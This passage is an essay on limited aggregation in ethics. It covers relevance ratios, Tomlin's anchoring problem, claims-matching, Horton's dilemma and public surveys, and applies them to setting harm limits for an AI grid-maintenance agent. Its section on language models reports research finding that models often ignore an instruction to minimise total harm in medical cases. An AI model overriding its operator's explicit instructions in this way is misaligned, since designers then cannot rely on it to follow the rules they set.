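The fading weight removes the sudden jump near 10, because it takes hundreds of people to outweigh the larger harm there. But the designer still has to decide where the weight reaches zero, and also has to choose how it declines. Voorhoeve's version is easier to turn into a limit.

### From a ratio to a harm limit

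The following derivation uses the last two clauses of Voorhoeve's principle, but it is not his. Suppose that everyone starts equally well off, and that one option would harm a single person by H while the other would harm each of n other people by b. By choosing the first option, the agent spares each of the n people a harm of b.

Their claims count only if b is at least r times H. Rearranged, this gives an upper limit on the harm to the single person:

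H ≤ b/r

If H is above this limit, the others' claims drop out. The single person then has the only relevant claim, and the agent has to spare them. If H is within the limit, the agent adds up the others' harms and chooses the first option only if the total is greater:

H < n × b

With a ratio of 0.1, an agent may harm somebody by at most 0.5 to spare other people flickers that would each do 0.05 of harm, even if the whole country would otherwise see one. It may harm somebody by up to 300 to spare other people harms of 30 each, provided that the total harm it prevents is greater than the harm it does.

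The number of people spared matters only up to a point. If the agent can spare three people a harm of 30 units each, it may do less than 90 units of harm to one person. With six people, the limit is 180. With more than ten, the relevance test keeps the limit at 300, however many people there are.

This derivation leaves out the extra strength that the third clause gives to the claims of people who are worse off. If the patient were so badly off that each unit of harm to them counted double, the most harm an agent could do to them to prevent flickers would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. It also takes a principle about whom to help and applies it to harm that the agent causes, and that step needs a separate defence.

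It covers only cases with two options, where everyone on the same side faces the same harm. Cases with more options, or with different harms on the same side, cause further difficulties. Mann notes that Campbell Brown's *Is Close Enough Good Enough?* (2020), a formal study of the view that harms must be close enough in size to count, calls Voorhoeve's way of handling three or more options a "global approach". Mann argues that this approach should be abandoned.

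An ordinary sum could also limit small harms by capping the total for harms of each size, but the cap would make the agent disregard some large harms too. Suppose flickers could never count for more than 0.5 in total, and harms of 30 could never count for more than 300. Ten harms of 30 already reach that cap, so preventing an eleventh would be worth nothing. Given the choice, the agent would spare ten people a harm of 30 and one person a flicker instead of sparing eleven people a harm of 30. Steuwer raises this objection to theories that cap the total badness of any one kind of harm. A relevance test avoids it because it removes small harms only when someone on the other side has much more to lose.

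### The grid and the case of one against ten

In the original grid example, each flicker is one two-thousandth as bad as the patient's outage, far below a tenth. The agent therefore spares the patient and lets the lights flicker, however many homes are affected. It does the same if a backup battery reduces the patient's harm to 19, which a fixed limit of 20 would have allowed.

Now suppose that nobody depends on medical equipment, and option A causes a longer flicker in one household, a harm of 0.4. This is within the limit of 0.5, and the harm it prevents adds up to 500, so the agent chooses A. Under the worst-off rule, the agent would let the lights flicker in all 10,000 homes to spare that household. Here limited aggregation leads to the same choice as the summed penalty, and most people would probably agree with it.

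These verdicts assume that a flicker is minor for everybody. Voorhoeve notes that colds are usually trivial but can turn into life-threatening lung infections. In a large population, we can be confident that leaving colds untreated will seriously harm someone, and that person has a relevant claim. Likewise, if a flicker would stop somebody's ventilator, the agent shouldn't record a harm of 0.05 for that home.

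Suppose the agent must harm one person by 100 or ten people by 30 each. With a ratio of 0.1, a harm needs to reach only 10 to count against 100, so all ten people have relevant claims. Their harms total 300, which is more than 100, so the agent harms the one person. If the group had only three people, their harms would total 90, and the agent would harm them instead. A per-person limit of 20 would forbid both options, while under the worst-off rule the agent would harm the group whatever its size.

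Neither result is obviously right. If a harm of 30 is a painful injury that heals and a harm of 100 is a permanent disability, many people would hesitate to disable one person to spare ten others the injury. They could reject the figures, choose a ratio above 0.3, or adopt the fading weight, which protects the one person until there are sixteen people on the other side. The grid verdict is the same for any ratio above 0.0005, so a designer can defend protecting the patient from flickers without knowing the precise ratio. The designer does need it to settle the case of one against ten.

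### What an agent would need to know

The principle doesn't let small harms add up against a much larger one, however many there are. It does let moderate harms add up, which its defenders see as an advantage. *Aggregation with Constraints* (2020) interprets the view as mainly claiming that very strong individual claims sometimes stand in the way of the best outcome. On that reading, the view's defenders can also concede Norcross's point about outcomes.

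The limit depends on how much harm each person on the other side faces. With a ratio of 0.1, a fixed limit of 20 matches it only when they each face a harm of 2. A limit of 20 is 40 times too high when they face flickers, and it can be far too low when they face harms of 30. A designer could still use a fixed limit for an agent with a narrow range of tasks, after checking how much harm those tasks typically spare each person.

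Defenders of limited aggregation mostly write about helping people. Voorhoeve restricts his discussion to public action against naturally occurring harms, and Steuwer defends his version only for cases of saving people from harm. The self-preference test may give a stricter ratio when someone causes the harm. Perhaps a person may keep their medicine to avoid paraplegia while a stranger dies, but few people would let them kill the stranger to avoid it. If people could give their own harm only twice the weight of a stranger's in such cases, the ratio would be 0.5. A harm of 30 would then be irrelevant to a harm of 100, and the agent would have to spare the one person facing the larger harm rather than the ten facing the smaller one.

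Lazar, however, stresses that the test is whether I would have to give up a benefit, not whether I would have to harm myself. Suppose a resident controls the switch and must either cut off the patient or lose their own power for a while. They would have to inflict one of the harms, which seems more demanding than letting a stranger have the medicine. This might allow them to favor themselves more, and so lower the ratio. The rescue cases don't show how to combine these two adjustments, so 0.1 is at best a starting point for an agent that causes harm.

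The agent can still use the principle to choose when both options badly harm someone. In the earlier choice between harms of 100 and 30, both claims are relevant and the agent chooses the harm of 30. When 2,000 flickers were added to that option, an agent following Beckers and colleagues' rule chose the harm of 100 instead. Under this principle, the agent ignores the flickers because they are far too small to count against a harm of 100.

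## Checking the rule on mixed groups and changed options

Real jobs are rarely as simple as the two-option cases behind the limit H ≤ b/r. One way of doing the maintenance might cut off a patient and also spoil the food in ten freezers, and the agent might have five ways to choose from. Tomlin objects that philosophers have tested relevance mainly on simple cases, and that the idea faces serious problems in more complex ones.

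Harms of 100, 11 and 5 show the problem with a relevance ratio of 0.1. A harm of 11 counts against a harm of 100 because it is above the threshold of 10. A harm of 5 counts against a harm of 11, but not against a harm of 100.

### Which harm sets the standard

Under Voorhoeve's principle, a claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it. Tomlin points out that this is ambiguous when a group is mixed, meaning that its members face different harms, and calls this the anchoring problem. Tomlin's "Anchor by Competition" reading compares each claim with the strongest claim on the other side, while the "Anchor by Strength" reading compares it with the strongest claim on either side. The two readings agree when everyone on the same side faces the same harm, which is why nobody had noticed the ambiguity.

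In one of Tomlin's cases, a rescuer can save either one person from death or ten people from severe impairment. Tomlin stipulates that ten severe impairments outweigh a death, so the rescuer should save the ten. Then ten people facing mild impairment join each side. Mild impairment counts against severe impairment but not against death.

Equal additions shouldn't change anything. But under Anchor by Competition, the ten newcomers on the dying person's side count, because the worst harm on the other side is severe impairment. The ten newcomers on the other side don't count, because they are up against a death. With harms of 100, 11 and 5, the totals are:

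| | Dying person's side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone joins | 100 | 10 × 11 = 110 |
| After ten people join each side | 100 + (10 × 5) = 150 | 110 |

The rescuer now has to save the dying person's side. Three newcomers on that side would have been enough, since 115 is more than 110, even if a billion people with the same mild impairment had joined the other side. This violates what Tomlin calls Equal Consideration for Equal Claims, the principle that equally strong claims should have equal weight in the decision.

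Anchor by Strength treats equal claims alike, but it can turn against a group when a stronger claim is added to that group. Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew who can save either a hundred people from mild impairment or ten from severe impairment. They head for the hundred, because the harms to that group total 500 and the harms to the ten total 110. Then they learn that someone in the larger group is dying, and their ethics adviser tells them to turn the boat around. The strongest claim is now a death, so the hundred mild impairments no longer count, and the one death counts for 100 against 110 for the ten severe impairments.

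A grid agent that followed this reading might keep the power on for a street of a hundred homes, then cut it after learning that a patient lived there. Tomlin's Principle of Addition rules this out, because adding a claim to a group should never make the group less worth saving. Tomlin tries two more readings, but each violates that principle in some other case, and Tomlin fears that no reading can satisfy both principles. If claims have to meet different standards, equal claims can get unequal treatment. If all claims have to meet a single standard, one serious new claim can disqualify the others on its own side.

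Mann (2020), in *The Relevance View*, replies to Tomlin that the internal logic of the relevance view is sound. A defender of Anchor by Competition can say that the rule applies the same test to everyone, since a harm of 5 counts against a harm of 11 but not against a harm of 100, whichever side it is on. That explains why the ten newcomers on each side are treated differently, but it doesn't make it easier to accept that three people can change the outcome when a billion people with the same complaint can't.

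### Matching harms before adding them up

Victor Tadros suggested that a claim could be irrelevant to one competing claim and still count against another. van Gils and Tomlin turned this into a procedure called Sequential Claims-Matching. The agent starts with the largest harm and cancels any equal harms on the other side. If the other side's relevant harms don't outweigh what remains, the agent spares the person facing the largest harm. If they do, the agent sets that harm aside along with just enough of those smaller harms to match it, then repeats the process with the largest harm left.

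In the lifeboat case, the death cancels 100 of the 110 units on the other side. The remaining 10 units belong to someone facing a harm of 11, so the hundred mild impairments count against those units and easily outweigh them, and the crew keeps going. In the case with ten newcomers on each side, two of the mild impairments on the dying person's side cancel the remaining 10 units. That leaves eight mild impairments against ten, so the rescuer still saves the larger group.

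Van Gils identifies two gaps in the procedure. When a harm could be matched with either of two sets of smaller harms, the procedure doesn't specify which to use, and the choice can change who is saved. It also doesn't specify whether, once matching has used up most of somebody's harm, a smaller harm must be relevant to the whole of it or only to the part left over. Van Gils favours the part left over, but notes that this could let trivial harms determine the outcome. Suppose matching leaves just 0.1 of the patient's 100 units. A flicker of 0.05 is large enough to count against 0.1, and three flickers would outweigh it, so the agent would cut off the patient.

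Steuwer prevents this by adding a veto. The agent still matches harms in order, starting with the largest, but a person facing a serious harm can veto counting any harms that are irrelevant to theirs if counting them would lead the agent not to spare that person. Steuwer argues that we owe a respectful justification to everyone we fail to save, and that telling a dying person we are busy preventing headaches would trivialize what they stand to lose. The patient can therefore veto counting the three flickers. In the lifeboat case, the mild impairments help the dying person, who has no reason to veto them.

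In *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, Hart (2022) objects that the veto can backfire, as the same three harms illustrate. Suppose an agent can spare either ten people a harm of 11 each or a hundred people a harm of 5 each. It spares the hundred. Now one patient facing a harm of 100 joins the ten, and two such patients join the hundred. The lone patient vetoes the harms of 5, so the total is now 210 on the lone patient's side and 200 on the other. The agent therefore switches sides and spares one patient instead of two.

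Hart also thinks it unfair to people with small harms that their claims count only when they help the person with the veto. Steuwer defends this asymmetry on the ground that counting small harms would disrespect the person with the veto only when it doesn't help that person. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about unfairness, but it doesn't help the two patients.

### Horton's dilemma

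In *Always Aggregate* (2018), Joe Horton argued that every form of limited aggregation faces a "fatal dilemma". In his cases, twenty lost arms outweigh a death, and 4,000 lost fingers outweigh twenty lost arms, but lost fingers don't count against a death.

Suppose we can save either one person from death or 4,000 people from each losing a finger. We should save the one. Now suppose each side also includes twenty people who will each lose an arm. This seems to give us no reason to change our minds, but Sequential Claims-Matching requires us to save the other group instead. If nineteen lost arms exactly match a death, nineteen of the lost arms on the 4,000's side cancel the death, and the twentieth cancels one of the lost arms on the dying person's side. That leaves nineteen lost arms on the dying person's side, which the 4,000 lost fingers outweigh.

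This is the first horn of the dilemma, and Hart (2024) gives a stronger version of it in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. Suppose a hundred people facing paraplegia join the dying person, and only five people facing the loss of a limb join the people who might lose a finger. Some matching rules would still switch to helping the second group, even though the first group gained more people with more serious claims.

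The second horn concerns combining two decisions. Suppose the maintenance job has a western part and an eastern part. In the west, the agent must harm either one patient by 100 or ten people by 11 each. In the east, it must harm either eleven people by 11 each or a hundred people by 5 each. If it decides each part separately, it harms the patient in the west, because 100 is less than 110, and the eleven people in the east, because 121 is less than 500.

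Now suppose a single switch controls both parts. Plan 1 harms the patient and the eleven people, and Plan 2 harms the ten and the hundred. The agent can split this choice into two comparisons in more than one way.

| Comparison | Harm under Plan 1 | Harm under Plan 2 | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient against the ten | 100 | 110 | Plan 1 |
| The eleven against the hundred | 121 | 500 | Plan 1 |
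| Patient against the hundred | 100 | 500, but irrelevant | Plan 2 |
| The eleven against the ten | 121 | 110 | Plan 2 |

The top two comparisons cover everybody and favour Plan 1. The bottom two also cover everybody but favour Plan 2, so whichever plan the agent chooses, it goes against one pair of verdicts. Steuwer and Hart both use examples like this to show that every version of limited aggregation has this problem.

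Hart concludes that Horton's dilemma isn't a real one, because defenders of limited aggregation can't escape the second horn and so gain nothing by accepting the first as well. The first horn is also worse, because one side loses even though it has become stronger in some respect and weaker in none. In the second, each side has an advantage, since the people harmed under Plan 1 face larger individual harms, but Plan 2 harms more people.

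Hart compares the second horn to picking a football team, where a team with the better player in every position can still lose to one that plays well together. Similarly, combining the two parts of the job makes better comparisons possible. Under Hart's rule, Match by Closeness, the agent matches each harm with the most similar harm on the other side. It would match the ten people with the eleven, leaving nothing that counts against the patient's harm, so it would choose Plan 2. Hart argues that people can accept losing out to others with similar claims more readily than to people with much weaker ones.

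The repairs therefore give different results for this job. Hart's rule and Steuwer's both spare the patient. Sequential Claims-Matching cancels the patient's harm against the ten people's, lets the hundred outweigh the eleven, and cuts the patient off. Van Gils also thinks Horton's argument fails, because it relies on an assumption close to one that defenders of relevance already reject. But Van Gils prefers a rule that falls on the first horn to one that falls on the second. Hart has the better case here, because a designer who wants to protect the patient can't easily accept a rule that withdraws the protection when more people on the patient's side turn out to be at risk.

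Horton gives an example that counts against the second horn too. A rescuer faces two pairs of buttons and may press one button in each pair. If the rescuer's arms are slightly too short to reach both pairs at once, there are two decisions, but if they are long enough, there seems to be only one. It would be absurd for arm length to determine whom the rescuer should save.

Hart replies that the rescuer has one decision if choosing in one pair restricts the choice in the other, and two if it doesn't. This holds whether the rescuer presses the buttons at once or in turn.

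This test is usable only if the agent knows about the connection before it starts. If the agent deals with the west first and doesn't know that one switch controls both parts, it will cut off the patient and commit itself to Plan 1. If it had considered the whole job under Hart's rule, it would have chosen Plan 2. Somebody could therefore change who gets hurt by splitting one work order into two.

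An agent would need to follow Hart's test even when the two parts are independent and it can choose any of the four combinations. Harming the ten and the hundred is better than harming the patient and the eleven, which is better than harming the patient and the hundred, which is better than harming the ten and the hundred. An agent that compared complete plans two at a time would therefore find each of these three plans worse than one of the others.

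### Adding a third option

The same thing can happen with a single job. Suppose the agent has three ways to do it:

- Option X harms one patient by 100.
- Option Y harms ten people by 11 each.
- Option Z harms a hundred people by 5 each.

The agent chooses X over Y, because 100 is less than 110, and Y over Z, because 110 is less than 500. But it chooses Z over X, because harms of 5 don't count against the patient's 100, so its choices aren't transitive. If it kept a current plan and compared it with one new proposal at a time, it could go from X to Z to Y and back to X without ever settling.

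When all three options are available, any choice conflicts with one of these comparisons. The agent must therefore violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding or removing an option it doesn't choose shouldn't change which of the others it chooses. If it picks Y, for example, removing Z would make it switch to X.

Tomlin finds the usual replies to these objections convincing. He sees no reason to expect "ought to be chosen over" to be transitive, though we might expect "better than" to be. Even a utilitarian's choices can go in a circle. Suppose that giving a prize to A would make other people happier than giving it to B, and giving it to B would make them happier than giving it to C. But C would be so miserable at losing to A that, in a choice between A and C, C should get the prize. The utilitarian can remove the circle by describing the options more fully,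 so that "giving A the prize and upsetting C" is a different option from "giving A the prize instead of B". Voorhoeve does something similar for relevance.

Respect for individuals can also explain why an extra option matters. Suppose rescuers can save either ten people from severe impairment or a hundred from mild impairment, and that they should save the hundred. If they then learn that they could save one dying person instead, they should switch to saving the ten. Voorhoeve and Kamm argue that it would be disrespectful to let someone die to spare the hundred mild impairment, but not to spare the ten severe impairment.

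This explanation doesn't transfer directly to side effects. In the rescue case, the dying person loses out whether the rescuers save the ten or the hundred. In the maintenance case, the patient is safe under both Y and Z, so respect for the patient gives the agent no reason to switch between them. Yet an agent that measured every harm against the largest one across all available options would choose Y when only Y and Z were available, but would ignore the harms of 5 and choose Z once X was available too.

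Tomlin raises a similar problem about hospital budgets. Suppose a hospital can cheaply save a dying patient and must then spend the rest of its money on either a few expensive treatments for severe impairment or many cheap ones for mild impairment. If it ignores the mild impairments because they are irrelevant compared with a death, it does so out of respect for the dying patient, whom it is already saving.

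A better way to apply the idea of respect would be to rule out X first, because the agent could spare the patient and the resulting harms would be too small to count. It could then choose Y over Z by comparing their totals. This gives a sensible reason for choosing X when Z is unavailable and Y when Z is available. But the patient's safety would depend on whether the agent's planning software had generated Z, an option the agent never takes, and anyone who could delete Z from the list could get the patient cut off.

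Voorhoeve's principle, read strictly, doesn't cover this choice. Two claims compete only if the agent can't satisfy both, and here it can spare any two of the three groups by harming the third. Tomlin makes this point about a hospital with $1 million, which could pay for two life-saving operations at $500,000 each or for a billion headache pills. The hospital could help any two of these people together, even though the choice looks like a contest between two groups.

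Mann (2020) argues that the view's core principles, suitably clarified, extend well beyond the simple cases. In a later thesis, *The Relevance View* (2026), Mann argues that plausible guidance for three or more options requires a "binary contrastive" account of moral reasons. Roughly, this means that a reason supports one option over a particular alternative, rather than supporting it outright. This account fits the three comparisons between X, Y and Z, but a designer would still need a rule for using those comparisons to choose one option.

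### What the simpler rules give up

No rule that gives each option a fixed score can reproduce all three comparisons, because X would have to score better than Y, Y better than Z, and Z better than X. Each of the simpler rules avoids this cycle by giving up at least one of the comparisons.

| Rule | X or Y | Y or Z | X or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance ratio of 0.1 | X | Y | Z |
| Summed penalty | X | Y | X |
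| Worst-off rule | Y | Z | Z |
| Fixed limit of 20, then smallest total | Y | Y | Z |

The summed penalty is the most consistent of these rules. Adding an option doesn't change the total harm of the others, and the total for a job is the same however the agent divides the job up. But under this rule the agent cuts off the patient to spare a hundred people a harm of 5 each.

The worst-off rule also gives each option a score that doesn't depend on the alternatives. If the two parts of a job affect different people, choosing the better option in each part never produces a worse plan overall. However, when the agent can't avoid one large harm, smaller harms don't affect the score. If every plan harms somebody by 100, a plan that also harms another person by 90 scores the same as one that also causes a flicker. A designer can fix this by having the agent compare the next-largest harms whenever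 plans tie. The agent will still harm a hundred people by 5 each rather than ten people by 11 each.

A fixed limit of 20, like the summed penalty, departs from the relevance rule in only one of the three comparisons. It forbids X, and the agent then chooses Y over Z because Y has the smaller total. The limit conflicts only with the rule's judgment that ten harms of 11 outweigh the patient's harm. Adding another option never changes whether an existing one is within the limit.

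But a fixed limit can go wrong when the agent combines decisions and some harm above the limit is unavoidable. Suppose the agent must harm somebody in the west by either 100 or 30. In the east, it can either harm one person by 25 or cause 10,000 flickers, for a total harm of 500. If it decides the eastern part separately, the limit protects that person and the agent causes the flickers. If it considers the whole job, all four combinations exceed the limit. An agent designed to minimize total harm when every option exceeds the limit will then harm the person in the east by 25, just because somebody in the west was going to be badly harmed anyway.

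The designer could instead tell the agent to harm as few people as possible above the limit, and to use total harm only to break ties. This would protect the person in the east again. It would also make the agent harm one person by 100 rather than two people by 21 each.

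## Checking the threshold against what people judge

Each of these rules conflicts with a judgment that many philosophers find obvious, so a designer has to decide which judgments to trust. Philosophers have mostly relied on their own reactions to the cases, but several researchers have asked the public for theirs.

In 1990, officials in Oregon ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public health programme for poor people, by how much health each dollar would buy. Capping teeth ranked above treating appendicitis that would otherwise kill the patient, and the state abandoned the ranking after a public outcry. *Balancing small against large burdens* (Voorhoeve, 2018) considers two reasons why people might have objected. They may have wanted the dying patient's loss to count for more, as in a Norwegian proposal that gives large health losses three times the weight of small ones, or they may have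 thought that no number of capped teeth could justify letting someone die. Only the second objection supports a per-person limit, because the first leads to a weighted sum, in which enough capped teeth could still outweigh a death.

### Deaths against toenail infections

Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) designed a survey that can separate these views. They recruited a broadly representative sample of the British public online and analysed the answers of 389 people. Each person read about three conditions: a fungal toenail infection that causes mild itching, paraplegia, and a disorder that kills people about thirty months after the first symptoms. Participants then advised the director of a health system who could fund only one of two programmes.

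Participants first chose which of two programmes to fund if each would cure 100 people. Those who chose the programme for the fatal disorder were then asked how many people the other programme would have to cure to be equally worth funding. They could give a number, say that some number would be enough but they didn't know what it was, or say that no number would be enough. They were therefore comparing the other programme with preventing 100 deaths rather than one.

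Most respondents (71%) said that no number of cured toenail infections could outweigh the deaths, but only 13% said the same of cured cases of paraplegia. When each person's two answers are combined, 33% said that curing enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh the deaths but curing toenail infections could not, as limited aggregation allows. Another 12% said that curing enough cases of either condition could outweigh them, as the summed penalty requires, and 12% said that neither could, as the worst-off rule requires.

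The remaining 44% fitted none of these views, mostly because they gave equal priority to curing 100 people of paraplegia and saving 100 people from death. Among everyone else, about a fifth added harms up without limit and more than half gave limited-aggregation answers. The 44% excludes some people who had rated paraplegia as almost as bad as the fatal disorder. Including them in that group lowers support for limited aggregation to 25% of the whole sample and for unlimited aggregation to 10%.

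The large group that gave equal priority is surprising because every rule considered so far except Taurek's gives priority to preventing the deaths when the groups are the same size. Luptakova and Voorhoeve note that a follower of Taurek could give this answer, because a person may arguably save themselves from paraplegia rather than save a stranger from death. Other respondents may have had different reasons. One who put the paraplegia programme first wrote that people with the fatal disease would not suffer indefinitely.

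Voorhoeve also reviews older surveys, including one of 42 students by Ubel and colleagues and one of 827 Americans by Damschroder and colleagues. Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, report three newer experiments, for which they recruited 383 people and analysed the answers of 324. In the first, participants judged whether a hospital should open an operating room for ten patients with acute appendicitis or for a larger number with something less serious.

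| Survey | Larger harm | Smaller harm | Share who said no number would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubel and colleagues (42 people) | Ten deaths | Small cyst on the hand | 40.5% |
| | Ten deaths | Benign brain tumour causing severe headaches | 4.8% |
| Damschroder and colleagues (827) | Ten people paralysed in all four limbs | Paralysis in one foot | 40% (for up to a million people) |
| | Ten people paralysed in all four limbs | Paraplegia | 7% (for up to a million people) |
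| Luptakova and Voorhoeve (389) | 100 deaths | Toenail infection | 71% |
| | 100 deaths | Paraplegia | 13% |
| Kneer and Viehoff (77) | Ten deaths | Small cyst on the hand | 94% |
| | Ten deaths | Benign brain tumour causing severe headaches | 68% |

In every survey, people were more likely to refuse to add up the smaller harms when those harms were much less serious, but the percentages varied enormously. About 5% of people in Ubel and colleagues' survey thought that no number of brain tumours could outweigh ten deaths, compared with 68% in Kneer and Viehoff's, which borrowed its conditions from the earlier survey.

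The wording probably explains part of this. Ubel and colleagues asked how many cures would "equal the benefit" of saving ten lives, while Kneer and Viehoff asked what the doctor should choose. Someone can believe that curing a billion cysts would do more good but that the doctor should still save the ten. Kneer and Viehoff's sample was also small, because 50 of the 127 people they recruited for this experiment failed attention or comprehension checks.

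### Breaking ties

Kneer and Viehoff's second experiment tested Kamm's judgment that a sore throat shouldn't decide which of two people lives. The 109 participants read about Sally, who has one dose of antidote and can reach only one of two women dying of snakebite. If she goes to the second woman, she can also treat the woman's husband. When he had a headache that would pass in half an hour, 55% said Sally should toss a coin. When she could spare him a chronic illness that causes a mild headache about once a week, only 22% chose the coin, and 67% said she should go to the couple.

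*Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* reports a repeat of this experiment with 309 people, in which 65% chose a coin toss in the brief-headache case and 37% did in the chronic-illness case. In another case, an ambulance can reach only one of two drivers who will otherwise become paraplegic. When a second person at one of the accidents had a bruised ankle, about half the participants chose a coin toss. When that person would otherwise lose a finger, about 60% sent the ambulance to that accident and a third still chose a coin toss.

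These answers support tossing a coin when the grid agent must cut off one of two patients and one option also causes a flicker. They also count against Sequential Claims-Matching, as Kneer and Viehoff point out. Under that procedure, the two deaths cancel out and the headache, the only harm left, determines who lives.

### Saving people and killing them

The hospital surveys ask only whom to help. *Playing with Trolleys* (Kelman and Kreps, 2014) studies cases in which someone has to be killed to save others. People usually say that a bystander may turn the runaway trolley, but may not push a large man off a bridge to stop it. Kelman and Kreps found that the first judgment is weaker than philosophers often assume. When people considered both cases together, many concluded that the bystander shouldn't sacrifice anyone in either case.

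Kelman and Kreps found a more robust difference between killing and saving. Drawing on their earlier study, they report that when everyone is already in danger, people readily accept saving the larger group but rarely consider it strictly obligatory. People are much less willing to add up lives when someone must be killed.

This gives a designer some reason to limit the harm an agent causes more strictly than the hospital surveys would suggest, at least when doing nothing would leave everyone unharmed. The grid example is different because the agent harms somebody whichever option it takes. In the trolley cases, people also weigh deaths against deaths, so their answers don't show whether they would let flickers count against an outage.

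The order of the questions also affects people's answers. People who considered saving cases alongside killing cases became much more willing to sacrifice one person in the killing cases, while their answers about saving hardly changed. A company that asked its customers about rescues first could therefore set a looser harm limit than one that didn't.

### A moral principle or a mistake

Voorhoeve offers two explanations of why people weigh the combined harm of many cases of paraplegia against a death, but don't do the same for toenail infections. The first is that they are following a moral principle like his own Aggregate Relevant Claims.

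The second explanation is that people handle large numbers badly. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll suggest that we may not feel much difference between saving 87 people and saving 88. If each additional cure feels less important than the last, the felt value of curing cysts might approach a ceiling below the felt value of saving ten lives. Curing brain tumours would have a higher ceiling, so enough cures could outweigh the lives. On this account the intuition is an error, because the last person cured matters as much as the first.

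Voorhoeve doubts that our sense of number works this way. Without training, it seems to be roughly logarithmic, so that each tenfold increase feels like an equal step. A logarithm has no ceiling, but it could still produce the same answers. Suppose that n harms of size b feel as bad as b × (1 + ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. A flicker for each of eight billion people would then feel only about 24 times as bad as a single flicker, or 1.2 in total, so no real population could outweigh the patient's harm of 100. Two harms of 60, however, would feel slightly worse than one of 100.

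Voorhoeve's other doubts are harder to answer. Education seems to change how people place numbers on a line, and most of the people in these surveys were well educated. A researcher would also have to show that people value lives saved in the same way they perceive numbers.

He proposes two tests. If people are following his principle, their views about adding up harms should match their views about how far they may favour themselves. Kneer and Viehoff's third experiment tested this with 138 people. Participants first considered a hospital that could either treat severed fingers or save one person each quarter from a fatal head injury, and 66% said no number of fingers could outweigh the life. They then stated the worst injury they would be morally required to accept to rescue a stranger from a burning building.

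Voorhoeve's explanation implies that people who think no number of lost fingers can outweigh a life should also think that they must give up a finger to save a life. But 41% of them said they were required to accept only something less serious, compared with 60% of people who thought that enough lost fingers could outweigh a life. That difference is in the direction Voorhoeve predicts, but the overall correlation was weak (0.16) and narrowly missed statistical significance.

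Kneer and Viehoff acknowledge that this doesn't refute Voorhoeve's rationale, which is about what morality permits rather than what people believe it permits. The burning building is also the wrong case on Lazar's reading of the test, because the rescuer has to injure their own body rather than give up a benefit. A closer case would be whether someone may keep medicine that would save their finger when a stranger needs it to survive.

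Voorhoeve's second test is whether people's choices form a cycle like the one among options X, Y and Z. Researchers would ask people to compare, two at a time, saving one life, curing a thousand moderate ailments and curing a million minor ones. Their choices could form a cycle if they followed his principle, but not if they gave each option a fixed felt value, however distorted.

A third explanation makes this test less decisive. *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments* (Voorhoeve, Stefansson and Wallace 2018) reports an experiment in which 79 people, most of them students, repeatedly chose which of two groups the National Health Service should treat. Health ranged from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health), and treatment restored everyone in the chosen group to 1.

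| Option | People treated | Health without treatment | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 0.95 | 2.40 |
| B | 27 | 0.91 | 2.43 |
| C | 19 | 0.87 | 2.47 |

Option B helps people who are worse off than those in A and does more good in total, so all the standard theories of justice favour it. Yet 58% of participants chose A at least two times out of three. They seem to have treated 0.95 and 0.91 as about the same and decided by the number of people. Most participants also preferred B to C, but most preferred C to A, where the difference in health was easier to notice. Voorhoeve and colleagues estimate that about two-fifths of participants ignored small differences in this way.

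A cycle could therefore come from a moral principle or from a shortcut. The choice between A and B helps tell them apart, because both groups' claims count under Voorhoeve's principle, which favours B, while the shortcut favours A. A survey with both kinds of question could test whether people whose choices form a cycle also mistakenly choose A over B.

Beckers and colleagues suspect a different mistake, in how people judge small probabilities. Norcross's argument compares one death with five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would cause five deaths on average. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people treat such a risk as almost zero in some stories and exaggerate it in others, such as one about poisonous gas in a city. People's verdict on headaches and deaths may then depend partly on which story they hear.

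### What language models choose

A designer who builds an agent on a language model also needs to know how the model handles these choices without a special rule. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models widely used in early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned off. Each model read pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing, with every pair shown in both orders, and chose the worse one. The descriptions covered seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, at six levels of severity.

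This gave 60 sets of choices. The model's choices fitted a single ranking of the seven wrongs in 36 sets if a probability of at least 0.5 counted as a preference, but in only 8 if the cutoff was 0.9. Swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or created or removed an inconsistency, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

When the researchers averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to rank wrongs consistently, with physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. Averaging can produce a consistent ranking even from circular preferences. Suppose that in one set of answers a model picks A over B and B over C with probability 0.9, but C over A with probability 0.6. In another set, it picks A over C with probability 0.9, but C over B and B over A with probability 0.6. Both sets are circular, but their average favors A over B, B over C and A over C, each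 with probability 0.65.

Defenders of limited aggregation accept some cycles, but nobody defends changing a moral verdict because the order of two sentences was reversed. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether models would be more consistent if they reasoned before answering.

*CORDA* (2026) tested ten models on familiar dilemmas. All ten diverted the trolley to save five people in over 90% of runs, but most let five patients die rather than kill a healthy person for their organs. In medical cases, models often ignored an instruction to minimise total harm if following it meant harming someone directly. If an engineer gives such a model a summed penalty as a written instruction, the agent may therefore not follow it.

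*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) includes statements about whether it is right to harm an innocent person to help several others, and *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compares groups of models with single models on similar dilemmas. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) examines aggregation, but of one person's good and bad acts. None of these tests compares many small harms with one large harm, and a limited search found no others that do. Voorhoeve's three comparisons would be a good starting point for such a test, if the researchers varied the order and examined each set of answers before averaging.

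### From survey answers to a number

Luptakova and Voorhoeve's survey allows a rough estimate of the relevance ratio. Respondents rated how hard each condition is to live with, from 0 to 100. On average, they rated the fatal disorder 82 points above the toenail infection and 23 points above paraplegia. If the fatal disorder scored 90, the toenail infection would score 8 and paraplegia 67. If we treat these scores as amounts of harm, someone who thinks that enough cases of paraplegia can together outweigh a death, but that no number of toenail infections can, has a relevance ratio between 0.09 and 0.74.

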